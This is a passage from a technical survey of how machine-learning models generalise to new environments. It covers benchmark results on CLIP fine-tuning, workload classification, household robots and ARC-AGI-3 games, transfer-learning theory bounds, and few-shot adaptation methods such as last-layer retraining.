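A simpler measure, the similarity between the test image and the nearest image in the pretraining data, predicted accuracy only weakly. Alignment predicted accuracy strongly, even after fine-tuning on the source domains. Accuracy was close to zero for some of the least aligned images and nearly perfect for the most aligned. Having a similar image in the pretraining data is evidently not enough if the network did not learn to connect it with the right word.

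They then divided the test images at an alignment of 0.21. They discarded images below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often contained the label as written text. The reference in the last row was trained on 80% of the images from all domains, including the target, and tested on the rest.

| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network, no fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
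| Plain pooled training | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Reference trained with target data | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CLIPood scored 27.6 points lower on the poorly aligned images. The reference's score fell too, by 15.2 points, so more than half of CLIPood's drop reflects harder images, many of which show the labelled object in only a small part of the picture. The avoidable gap between the two still tripled, from 6.3 points to 18.7.

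Most of this gap comes from one dataset, TerraIncognita, which contains wildlife camera photographs. Averaged over the other four datasets, CLIPood scored 90.0% on well-aligned images and the reference scored 90.4%, so there was almost no avoidable gap. On poorly aligned images, CLIPood scored 66.4% and the reference 74.0%. On TerraIncognita, CLIPood scored 30 points below the reference even on well-aligned images, and 63 points below it on poorly aligned ones.

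Alignment therefore does not explain everything. The reference may also be unusually strong on the wildlife photographs, because randomly splitting pictures from fixed cameras puts near-copies of some test images into its training data. The results still support Teterwak and colleagues' main conclusion that current methods mostly exploit what the network learned in pretraining, and learn little from the source domains that helps with what pretraining did not teach.

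### More sources, and a target unlike all of them

For many kinds of data, no pretrained model comparable to CLIP exists, so training more widely means collecting data from more source environments. Oppelt and colleagues tested how well this works with networks that classify a person's task as demanding or easy from heart activity, breathing, eye movements and similar signals. They had recordings of 83 people doing a laboratory memory test, driving in a simulator or playing one of two video games. For each task, they compared a network trained on that task with one trained on all the others, always testing on people absent from training. They measured performance by AUROC, the same ranking score as the AUC used for the chest X-rays. A score of 0.5 is chance.

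| Target task | Trained on the target task | Trained on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Memory test | 0.766 | 0.713 |
| *Overcooked! 2* | 0.784 | 0.719 |
| *Hogwarts Legacy* | 0.878 | 0.786 |
| Driving | 0.879 | 0.411 |

Leaving the target task out of training lowered the scores of this network and a smaller one by 0.05 to 0.09 on the first three tasks and by 0.47 to 0.48 on driving. The network's driving score of 0.411 is worse than guessing, so it tended to rate easy driving periods as more demanding than hard ones. It was also confident when wrong, and the average difference between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.07 to 0.45.

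More variety in the sources did not generally help. To separate variety from quantity, the researchers cut the mixed training sets down to the size of the single-task ones. The mixed sets did much better than driving data alone, by 0.25 to 0.51, because driving was a poor source for the other tasks. When driving was the target, a mixed set was often worse than a single source, by 0.10 to 0.17. Other differences were small, and adding more data from the same tasks had no consistent effect. Variety protected against relying on one bad source, but the full mixture significantly beat the best single source in only one of eight comparisons.

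The modest losses on the two games also depended on having training data from the same study. The researchers recorded the games and the driving in separate studies, at different times and mostly with different people, but included the memory test in both. When they tested on one game, the training data still contained the memory test and the other game from the same study. When they removed the whole games study from training, the scores on the games fell to 0.517 and 0.581.

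The driving failure was mostly specific to driving, since the change of study explained only about a fifth of it. Incompatible answers between driving and the other tasks do not fully explain it either, because a network trained on all the tasks, including driving data from other people, scored 0.845 on driving, against 0.851 for one trained on driving alone. The driving labels were less consistent than they could have been, because "easy" driving consisted only of resting periods, but the same was true of *Hogwarts Legacy*, where the network transferred fairly well.

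The test was slightly easier than a true zero-shot one because the researchers rescaled most signals using a person's whole recording of each task, which requires unlabelled data from the target. In a related test, rescaling each 40-second stretch separately lowered the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.81.

### How many samples each source needs

Someone collecting data for several environments must also decide how many samples to take from each. Earlier theory, including worst-case bounds by Dwork and colleagues, assumed that every training domain supplies enough. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a requirement for the average number $N$ of samples per domain when there are $E$ domains:

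$$N \ge \frac{\chi}{2\epsilon^2 E} + \frac{\kappa d}{\epsilon m}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is how far the training loss may exceed that of the best rule for each domain, $d$ measures how flexible the model is, and $m$ measures how clear-cut the correct answers are. $\chi$ and $\kappa$ depend on factors such as the required confidence. Only the first term shrinks as domains are added. If it is 600 for a single domain and the second term is 500, the formula gives 1,100 samples for one domain, 560 per domain for ten and 506 per domain for a hundred.

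However, the proof relies on an unjustified assumption that one rule fitted to all the domains has no more training loss than rules fitted to each domain separately. In fact, the separate rules always fit at least as well. Under concept shift between the training domains, a common rule can keep a large loss however many samples there are, even though Zheng's bound goes to zero. If the same rule is best in every domain, this problem doesn't arise, but there is also no reason to require a fixed minimum number of samples per domain. The guarantee from standard theory then depends on the total number of samples, so a few from each of very many domains can be enough.

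Zheng's bound on the target error contains another term, the average distance between the source and target distributions. More samples from the same sources don't change this average, and a new source reduces it only if that source is closer to the target than the existing ones are on average. The distance can reach about 1.67, but once it passes 0.35 the bound exceeds the largest possible loss and guarantees nothing.

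### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Adding training environments worked in homes. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, built π0.5 (2025), a model that controls a two-armed, wheeled robot to tidy kitchens and bedrooms. The company trained versions of it on household data from between 3 and 104 locations and tested them in rooms absent from training. Performance rose steadily with the number of locations. With about 100 locations, the model did nearly as well as a version also trained on data from the test rooms.

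Data from a hundred homes were enough only when combined with a great deal of other data. The household recordings from this kind of robot totaled about 400 hours and made up 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from other robots and from sources such as captioned web images. Performance dropped when the company left out the data from other robots.

Homes differ in layout and furniture, but nearly all have sinks, drawers and plates, so a new home is mostly a new arrangement of things the robot has handled elsewhere. The 104 training locations also cover much of the usual variation. In the driving study, Oppelt and colleagues had only a few tasks, and a memory test or a cooking game gives no indication of how a driver's eyes move on a demanding road.

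### Games without instructions

General-purpose AI models have the broadest training, so it is hard to find an environment they have not seen. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs reasoning tests, invented new ones for its benchmark, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls and the goal by making moves. The designers avoided words, numbers and resemblances to existing games. They published 25 games as a demonstration and designed the private games used for scoring to be different and harder.

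The score depends on efficiency as well as success. If a typical successful human needs $h$ actions for a level and the model needs $a$, the model earns $(h/a)^2$. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 therefore earns 1%. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, people could solve every game, but Claude Opus 4.6, the best of four leading models, scored only 0.5%.

Models had largely mastered it within eight months. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures he quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

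The two setups differ in what a model can remember. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes these setups for Astra's predecessor, which scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one in September. At one setting, the predecessor needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

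Memory explains only part of the progress. In OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, the same kind of change raised the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the easier public games, still far below the later models' near-perfect scores on the private ones.

High scores on the earlier ARC tests did not guarantee high scores on this one. The earlier tests use static puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. In ARC Prize's published results, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the second generation of puzzles in July and 7.78% on the games. In November, a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.55% on the games. Both kinds of test use coloured grids and simple ideas about objects, but the games also require the solver to explore and find the goal.

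### Whether breadth removes the gap or moves its boundary

Wider training can close a gap by making the training data cover the target. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this happened with the static puzzles. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles and solve them, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the successful reasoning. Each private test puzzle is then new to the model but similar to many it was trained on. As evidence, the paper reports that Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering. This shows that the model had learned the puzzles' format, but not how much of its score came from training on similar puzzles.

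Teterwak and colleagues raise the same issue for images. Standard tests treat sketches and product photographs as unseen domains, but both are common on the web and therefore in the pretraining data. Good results on these images are useful in practice, but they are not evidence that the network can handle a kind of image it was never trained on. The cyclone experiment was consistent with this, since only strong storms from elsewhere in the tropics could partly substitute for the missing ones.

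These cases fit the view that broader training extends the range of environments a model can handle but doesn't make that range unlimited. The avoidable gap nearly disappears where the broad training data cover the target environment and remains large where they don't, as with driving and the wildlife cameras. An average over many test environments can hide this difference because it depends on how many of those environments the training data cover.

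That explanation fits the games less well, because their designers kept the private games separate from the public examples. Developers could still have trained on large numbers of similar invented games, and the scores alone can't rule this out. Preparation on a few games does not always transfer to others, even within the benchmark. Researchers used three public games to build a set of aids for Claude Opus 4.6, then tested it on other games. The aids raised the model's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1% but left its score on another at 0%. The later models' near-perfect scores across all the private games therefore indicate a more general ability, though ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

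GPT-6 Astra worked out each game's rules while playing. It tried actions, observed the results and recorded the game's mechanics in a compact notation of its own, which it then used to plan. Broad training had given it a way to learn new rules quickly from data it collected in the target environment, without any change to its weights.

A model that learns in this way can, in principle, cope with concept shift, which no fixed rule can do however broad its training. For example, two games may show the same screen but require opposite moves, and the model can tell which game it is playing after a few trial actions. An X-ray network in a new hospital cannot do this because it gets one image and no feedback, so it needs someone to supply labelled examples.

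## What a small target sample is worth in theory

Specialists have to spend time labelling examples from a new hospital, so it matters how much each example reduces the error and to what extent source data, which is easier to obtain, can replace it. Theoretical estimates of a target example's value range from almost nothing to a great deal, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how much has to be learned from the target labels.

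### Source error plus distance

The best-known guarantee comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let $P$ be the source distribution and $Q$ the target, and let $H$ be the set of rules that training chooses from, such as all settings of a network's weights. Every rule $h$ in $H$ then satisfies

$$R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(P,Q) + \lambda$$

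The first term on the right is the rule's source error. The second is half the divergence between the environments. Two rules in $H$ may disagree more often on inputs from one environment than on inputs from the other, and half the divergence is the largest such difference in disagreement rates for any pair of rules. Engineers can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single rule in $H$ achieves. It is large under severe concept shift because no rule does well in both environments.

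To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the best joint rule, which achieves $\lambda$. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two rules disagree in the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate in the source by at most half the divergence. The rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate in the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

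Suppose $H$ contains only two rules from the earlier example, "follow A" and "follow B". Rule A has 10% error in both environments, while B has 5% in the source and 80% in the target. The best joint rule is A, so $\lambda$ is 20%. The rules disagree on 14% of source inputs and 74% of target inputs, so half the divergence is 60%. For B, the bound is 5 + 60 + 20 = 85%, close to its true target error of 80%. For A, the bound is 90%, although its true target error is 10%, because a single bound that covers every rule has to allow for the worst one.

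This bound does not depend on the number of target labels, because the divergence and $\lambda$ depend only on the two environments and on $H$. Ben-David and colleagues treat target labels in a separate result, about training on a weighted mixture of the source and target errors. If the target error has weight $\alpha$ and the source error has weight $1-\alpha$, the mixture differs from the true target error by at most $(1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}d(P,Q)+\lambda\right)$. A larger $\alpha$ reduces this discrepancy but makes the result depend more on a small and noisy target sample.

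This helps an engineer choose the weights, but it is only an upper limit on the error of one method. Finding out what target labels are worth also requires a lower limit on the error of every method.

The divergence can also make source data look much less useful than it is. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) gives an example in which each rule answers 1 if a measurement exceeds some threshold and 0 otherwise. The correct threshold is 0.5 in both environments. Source measurements are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and target measurements between 0 and 1. The thresholds 0 and 1 disagree on half of the source inputs and all of the target inputs, so the bound of Ben-David and colleagues adds 50 points to the source error, however much source data there is. Yet no rule's target error is more than twice its source error, so enough source data can bring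 the target error as close to zero as one likes.

### The transfer exponent

Hanneke and Kpotufe replace the divergence with a measure of how fast target error falls as source error falls. They work with excess error, which is a rule's error minus the lowest error of any rule in $H$:

$$\mathcal{E}_P(h) = R_P(h) - \min_{h' \in H} R_P(h')$$

and likewise for $Q$. A number $\rho$ is a transfer exponent from $P$ to $Q$ if there is a constant $C$ such that every rule $h$ in $H$ satisfies

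$$C \cdot \mathcal{E}_P(h) \ge \mathcal{E}_Q(h)^{\rho}$$

The smallest such $\rho$ is the most informative. With $C = 1$, a rule with 1% excess error in the source has an excess error in the target of at most 1% if $\rho$ is 1, 10% if $\rho$ is 2, and about 22% if $\rho$ is 3.

Unlike a distance, the exponent can differ between the two directions. Suppose the correct threshold for a measurement is 0, and target measurements are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Source measurements have the same distribution below 0, but above 0 their density at the value $t$ is $t$, so they are rare just above 0 and more common towards 1. A rule that puts the threshold at a positive $t$ instead of 0 errs on a share $t/2$ of target inputs but only $t^2/2$ of source inputs. At $t = 0.2$, that is 10% in the target and 2% in the source. Halving the target error requires cutting the source error to a quarter, so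 $\rho$ is 2. In the opposite direction the exponent is 1, because no threshold has a higher error in the source than in the target. Target data are therefore good for learning about the source, but source data are poor for learning about the target because they contain few cases just above the correct threshold.

The exponent can also be below 1, which means that source samples are worth more than target samples. Hanneke and Kpotufe call this super-transfer. It can happen when the source has more cases near the boundary between answers, or when its labels are less noisy, as when laboratory data are used to learn about field conditions.

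If the same rule is best in both environments, the exponent determines what the two samples are worth together. For $n_P$ source samples and $n_Q$ target samples, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, give the best achievable excess error in the target, ignoring constants, as

$$\left(n_P^{1/\rho} + n_Q\right)^{-1/(2-\beta)}$$

The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, describes how clear-cut the labels are. When $\beta$ is 1, any rule that differs from the best one on many inputs also makes many more errors, so a wrong rule is easy to detect. When $\beta$ is 0, a rule can differ from the best one on many inputs and have almost the same error, because the labels of those inputs are nearly random. With 10,000 samples, all from the target, the formula gives an excess error of 0.01% for $\beta = 1$ and 1% for $\beta = 0$.

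The source data enter the formula as if they were $n_P^{1/\rho}$ target samples. This is their effective sample size, and it shrinks quickly as $\rho$ grows:

| Transfer exponent $\rho$ | Target samples that a million source samples are worth | The same after adding 100 target samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 100 | 200 |

A hundred target labels are negligible in the first row, but in the last row they are worth as much as the million source samples and reduce the excess error by about 30% to 50%, depending on $\beta$. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates because the formula leaves out constants.

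The sum of two positive numbers is at most twice the larger one, so an engineer who uses only the dataset with the larger effective size gets an excess error at most twice the best achievable one, again apart from constants. Hanneke and Kpotufe likewise describe the best rate as the one reached by ignoring the less informative dataset.

That person has to know which dataset to ignore. Training one model on each dataset and comparing them on held-out target data is a noisy way to find out when the target sample is small. It guarantees only an excess error of about $1/\sqrt{n_Q}$, even if the source data alone would give a far lower one. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that another procedure reaches the best rate and does not require knowing $\rho$. Among all the rules that do nearly as well as possible on the source data, it picks the one that does best on the target sample.

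All this depends on the best source rule also being the best in the target. If it is not, training on source data alone cannot reduce excess error in the target below that rule's, and only target labels can remove the remaining excess.

### Noisier labels and several sources

Source samples can also lose value because their labels are less reliable. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, study environments where the inputs are nearly the same and each input has the same more likely label, but the probability of that label differs. For example, online workers might label a large set of samples and experts a small one.

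They describe the difference with an exponent $\gamma$. If the likelier answer has probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + s$ in the target, it has probability at least $\tfrac{1}{2} + C s^{\gamma}$ in the source, where $C$ is a constant. With $\gamma = 2$ and $C = 1$, online workers may be right only 51% of the time on an input that experts label correctly 60% of the time.

The effective size of the source sample is then

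$$n_P^{(2b+m)/(2\gamma b+m)}$$

where $m$ is the number of input features and $b$, at most 1, measures how gradually the odds change between similar inputs. With two features and $b = 1$, a million source labels are worth about 10,000 target labels if $\gamma$ is 2, and about 1,000 if $\gamma$ is 3. The formula does not cover inputs for which the likelier answer itself changes, as with the chest X-rays whose diagnosis changed after 2020.

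The effective sizes of multiple source environments don't reliably add up. In their paper on multitask learning, Hanneke and Kpotufe consider many sources that all share the target's best rule. When labels are clear-cut ($\beta = 1$), pooling all the data is nearly optimal. With noisier labels, someone who knew how each source relates to the target could do better as the number of sources grows, but no method can guarantee this improvement from the samples alone. Correctly ranking the sources by closeness to the target is enough to recover nearly all of the improvement. Knowing which hospitals most resemble the new one can make up for some missing labels.

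### When the two datasets complement each other

Hanneke and Kpotufe show in *Help Me Help You* (2026) that the result that one dataset might as well be thrown away holds for some pairs of environments but not for others. If it held for all pairs, few-shot adaptation would be nearly pointless, since its purpose is to combine a little target data with a lot of source data.

The transfer exponent describes the worst target error among all the rules that do well in the source. With spurious features, that error can be very large, yet a few target labels may be enough to exclude the rules that produce it. In one of their examples, two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the source but vary independently in the target. In both environments, the correct answer is $x_1$ plus noise. The engineer considers only rules that multiply one of the two features by some number $c$.

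A million source samples are enough to tell that $c$ should be very close to 1, but not which feature to use. If the features and the noise all have variance 1, a rule that uses $x_2$ with $c = 1$ has an excess squared error of 2 in the target. The right feature fits twenty target samples better, but they give only a rough estimate of $c$, which leaves an excess error of about 1/20.

Combining the two samples works much better. The source data supply $c$, so the target labels are needed only to choose between two fully specified rules. If the features and the noise are normally distributed, the wrong rule fits better in about one in 40 target samples of size ten, and in about one in 400 of size twenty. With twenty labels, the expected excess error is about 0.005, a tenth of the excess error from using the target labels alone.

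This advantage depends on the choice being between separate candidates. If the engineer also allows rules that use both features, $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, then any weights that add up to 1 fit the source perfectly, and the engineer has to use the target labels to estimate $w_1$, which can take any value. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that, by their measure, combining the datasets never beats using the better one alone if the set of rules contains every weighted average of its members and the loss is convex, which means that the loss of the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Ordinary linear regression meets both conditions. A neural network usually doesn't meet the first, because the average of two networks' outputs is generally not the output of another network of the same size.

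Hanneke and Kpotufe note that their theory does not capture savings from structure that the source and target share. For example, even with both features allowed, the source data reduce the number of unknown weights from two to one, which roughly halves the error that a given number of target labels leaves. If the source data settled 990 of 1,000 weights, the error would fall by a factor of about 100.

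They also show that common methods can do harm. If an input's correct answer is 0 in the source and 1 in the target, a model trained on the pooled data gives the answer from whichever environment supplied more samples. A procedure similar to fine-tuning, which considers only rules with low source error, excludes the right answer for the target from the start.

Their own procedure finds the rules that remain plausible given the target sample and those that remain plausible given the source sample. It returns any rule in both sets. If there is none, it returns the rule that fits the source best among those plausible given the target sample. Constants aside, it never does worse than learning from the target labels alone. It is practical to compute for linear regression, but for most other problems it is mainly a theoretical construction.

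### A worst case in which few labels save nothing

*Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) reaches a pessimistic conclusion about small target samples. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu want to build a diagnostic tool for a rural population from data collected at $k$ well-funded hospitals. They assume that some rule in $H$ has an error of at most $\alpha$ at every hospital, but nothing about how the rural patients relate to the hospital patients. An adversary may choose all of these populations.

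No method can guarantee a low target error under such conditions, so Dwork and colleagues set a relative goal. A survivor is a rule whose error is at most $\beta$ at every hospital, where $\beta$ is now an error threshold somewhat above $\alpha$. With source data alone, there is no reason to expect one survivor to do better in the target than another. They therefore ask only that the learned model do as well in the target as the worst survivor, within a margin $\varepsilon$ and with probability at least $1-\delta$. This guarantee is strong only if every survivor does well there.

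Without target data, the number of source samples needed in the worst case is, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\; k\left(d + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension of $H$, a measure of flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs for which $H$ contains a rule for every possible combination of answers. If $\alpha$ is 5% and $\beta$ is 10%, the fraction at the front is 40. The amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of hospitals, $k$. If a survivor is allowed to exceed $\beta$ at a small share $\gamma$ of the hospitals, $1/\gamma$ replaces $k$. With 100 hospitals and a share of 10%, that reduces the data needed about tenfold. The guarantee is then weaker, because the worst rule in a larger set of survivors may be worse.

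One might expect a few labelled rural patients to reduce the need for hospital data as well. Dwork and colleagues prove that in the worst case they do not, apart from a constant factor, until their number reaches the order of

$$\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

With that many target labels, one can learn from them alone and ignore the hospitals. For $d = 100$, $\delta = 1\%$ and $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the expression comes to about 42,000. If the survivors make no errors in the target, $\varepsilon$ replaces $\varepsilon^2$ in the expression and the number falls to about 2,100, which is again about what learning from the target alone requires.

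The proof constructs a case in which each input is a long string of bits and each rule outputs one of those bits. One special rule has error $\alpha$ at every hospital. The other rules form $k$ groups of $M$, one per hospital. The rules in a group have an error just above $\beta$ at their own hospital and $\alpha$ everywhere else, so only data from that hospital can distinguish them from the special rule. In the target, the correct answer agrees with the special rule's bit a little more than half the time, and with every other bit exactly half the time.

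To succeed, the learner has to identify the special rule, which takes information of order $\ln M$, and each target label supplies only about $\varepsilon^2$. If the target sample supplies half of the information, the other half has to come from the hospitals, and the learner still needs data from every one of them.

This theorem limits how much source data a small target sample can replace, which is partly why it does not contradict the practical success of few-shot adaptation. Engineers who adapt a trained network usually have plenty of source data already, and want to know how far the target labels will lower the error. In the constructed case, unlimited source data would leave only the special rule, which is also the best one in the target, so target labels could not improve on it. Where several rules survive, as in the example with two features, a few target labels can be enough to find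 one that is far better than the worst. Dwork and colleagues' goal does not measure that improvement, because it compares the model only with the worst surviving rule.

The two examples also differ in the number of candidate rules. Twenty labels are nearly always enough to choose between two finished rules. The constructed case has about $2^d$ rules, and the number of labels needed to find the right one grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, so roughly with $d$.

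### Environments that differ in few respects

A small target sample can therefore be enough if the source data leave little to estimate. Label shift is the simplest example. In the earlier cough example, the only unknown at a new site is the share of people who are ill. If the true share is 20%, a random sample of 100 people with known diagnoses estimates it with a standard error of 4 points. An estimate of 16%, one standard error below the true share, would put the chance that a person with the cough is ill at 63%, when the correct figure is 69%. Keeping the source's share of 1% would put that chance at 8%.

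Most environments differ in more than one number, but the same reasoning applies if the differences are confined to a few dimensions. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, assume that the answer in environment $t$ is

$$y = w_t \cdot \phi(x) + \text{noise}$$

The function $\phi$ turns an input of $d$ numbers into $k$ features and is the same in every environment. Only the $k$ weights $w_t$ differ between environments, which is a limited kind of concept shift.

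The method first fits $\phi$ and all the weights to $T$ source environments with $n_1$ samples each. It then keeps $\phi$ fixed and fits $k$ new weights to $n_2$ target samples, which is the reasoning behind refitting only the last layer of a network. When $\phi$ is linear, the excess squared error in the target is at most of the order of

$$\frac{dk}{n_1 T} + \frac{k}{n_2}$$

in units of the noise variance. The first term is the cost of learning $\phi$, which consists of $dk$ numbers, from all the source samples together. The second is the usual cost of estimating $k$ weights from $n_2$ samples. Without the shared features, the engineer would have to estimate $d$ weights from the target sample, at a cost of $d/n_2$.

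Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, 10 shared features, 50 source environments with 20,000 samples each, and 200 target samples. Ignoring constants, learning the features contributes an error of 0.01 and learning the new weights contributes 0.05, for a total of 0.06. Learning from the 200 target samples alone would give an error of 5, and matching 0.06 would take nearly 17,000 target samples. Extra target labels cannot reduce the total below 0.01 while the learned features $\phi$ stay fixed, so learning from scratch does equally well with about 100,000 target samples.

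*Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (2020) obtains a similar result for linear features. It states that the saving is large when there are far fewer shared features than inputs and the ratio of source samples (those used to learn the features) to target samples is much larger than the square of the number of features. With 10 features and 200 target samples, that means far more than 20,000 source samples.

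The final layers of real networks often have thousands of features, so $k$ can be large. Du and colleagues also cover this case, for linear features and two-layer networks, by limiting the size of the weights instead of the number of features. In the linear version, the target part of the error depends on how much the inputs vary in their most variable direction. The inputs' total variation over all directions, which can be many times larger, affects only the source part.

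These guarantees rest on several premises, each of which can fail in real environments. The most basic is that the shared features contain everything the target needs. If the target's answers also depend on something that $\phi$ discards, no choice of $k$ weights can recover it, and the error levels off however many labels the engineer adds. A network that learned a shortcut instead of the feature that transfers would have this problem. The engineer then has to adjust the features too, which brings back part of the dependence on $d$.

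The source inputs must also vary in every direction in which the target inputs vary. Du and colleagues require the variance in each direction to be at least $c$ times as large in the source as in the target, and their guarantee weakens in proportion to $1/c$. If some measurement has 100 times as much variance in the target as in the source, $c$ is at most 0.01. If the measurement never varies in the source, $c$ is zero and there is no guarantee. Conditions missing from the training data, such as the strong cyclones withheld from FourCastNet, can violate this requirement.

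Even with suitable inputs, the source environments must differ enough that their weights cover all $k$ directions about evenly, which takes at least $k$ environments. Fifty hospitals that combine the features in the same proportions reveal only that one combination. If a new hospital combines them differently, predicting its outcomes requires features that weren't needed to fit the source data.

Earlier theory assumed instead that the environments are random draws from some population of environments. Du and colleagues point out that this assumption alone is too weak, because in some cases the error cannot fall faster than $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of environments, however many samples each environment has.

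The guarantee for the linear case holds only on average over possible targets whose weights are spread about evenly across the shared features. It does not protect against a target that depends mainly on the combination of features the sources covered worst. An adversary of the kind Dwork and colleagues allow could choose such a target.

Whether two real environments differ in only a few respects has to be tested, and the earlier examples give mixed evidence. Zhao and colleagues' small language models learned a missing combination of familiar operations from very few examples. But Pan and colleagues' radio system kept improving as local examples rose from hundreds to thousands, so a few hundred had evidently not captured how one site's walls and buildings differ from another's.

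## How a trained network is adapted with few samples

A handful of labels can't determine millions of weights, so an engineer adapting a network has to decide which parts to leave unchanged. The methods range from recomputing a few averages inside the network to retraining every weight. Changing fewer parts means there is less to estimate from the new samples, but it works only if the unchanged parts still suit the new environment.

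### Resetting normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain normalisation layers, which keep each internal feature on a standard scale. Such a layer stores the feature's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the source data and turns every value $z$ into

$$s\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + t$$

where $s$ and $t$ are learned weights. If a new scanner makes every image brighter, the feature's mean moves, and later layers receive values outside their usual range. The engineer can run target images through the network, recompute $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and replace the old ones. This requires no labels. It can repair differences that shift or stretch whole features, such as brightness and contrast, but it does not stop a network from following a shortcut.

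The new statistics can reflect the sample rather than the environment. The mean of 20 independent values has a standard error of 0.22 standard deviations. The mix of labels in the sample also affects the statistics. Suppose a feature averages 1 in ill patients and 0 in healthy ones, and 10% of source patients are ill, so the stored mean is 0.1. If all 20 target scans come from ill patients, the new mean is about 1, so the layer gives ill patients roughly the values that healthy ones had before.

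A*STAR's *Machine learning models graduate to the real world* (2023) describes a method that tunes these statistics with a small sample from the new environment. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning is All You Need for Source-free Domain Adaptation*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2023) tested a version that also trains the output layer. On pictures of everyday objects in an unfamiliar style, with three labelled examples per class, this version raised accuracy from 59.3% to 65.5%, while fine-tuning all the weights raised it to 70.4%. The comparison slightly favours fine-tuning, because Lee, Seo and colleagues tuned its learning rate (the size of each training step) but used published settings for the other method.

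### Refitting the output layer

The rest of the network computes features, and the output layer combines them into an answer. To refit the output layer, an engineer discards its weights, runs the labelled target samples through the rest of the network, and fits new weights to the resulting features.

The earlier example with features A and B shows why a few labels can be enough. The source-trained output weights are 2.20 for A and 2.94 for B, so the network follows B and is right only 20% of the time in the target. Of 20 labelled target samples, B is right on about 4 and A on about 18, and the chance that B is right on at least as many as A is less than one in a million. With plentiful target data, A would keep its weight of 2.20 and B's would become $\ln(0.20/0.80) = -1.39$. The network would then always follow A and be right 90% of the time. Twenty samples give only rough estimates of these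 weights, but the network gives the same answers as long as A's weight is positive and larger in size than B's.

All this assumes that the network still computes A. Earlier research had often blamed shortcuts on poor features, which would make refitting useless. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), using pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In 95% of the training pictures, the background matched the bird. The trained network's lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background was 74.9%. After they refitted its output layer on separate pictures with equal numbers of each combination, its lowest accuracy rose to 92.9%.

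When the task was to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, and only 1% of the training images showed blond men, the worst-group score rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell by about 4 points in both cases, because the network lost a clue that was useful in the source.

The features were better than the original scores suggested. A network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds scored 38.4% on the worst combination of bird and background, but 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Pretraining on ordinary photographs may have supplied the bird features, so the researchers also trained networks from scratch on images made of two stacked pictures. The top picture was an easy digit that always matched the answer in training, and the bottom one was the true but harder cue. These networks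 got every image in the worst group wrong. With a refitted output layer, they could still classify the bottom picture accurately when it showed a digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or truck.

Later studies reported that refitting helped even when the new data had the same imbalance as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, attribute this mainly to better group balance in the new data. When they matched the group balance of the new data to that of the training data, refitting brought no improvement. A target sample therefore corrects a shortcut only to the extent that the shortcut fails in that sample.

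Overfitting is a bigger risk with a real output layer than in the two-feature example. A real layer may have thousands of features, so countless sets of weights can fit 20 samples perfectly. To reduce this risk, Kirichenko and colleagues used a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and averaged the weights from ten fits to different balanced subsets.

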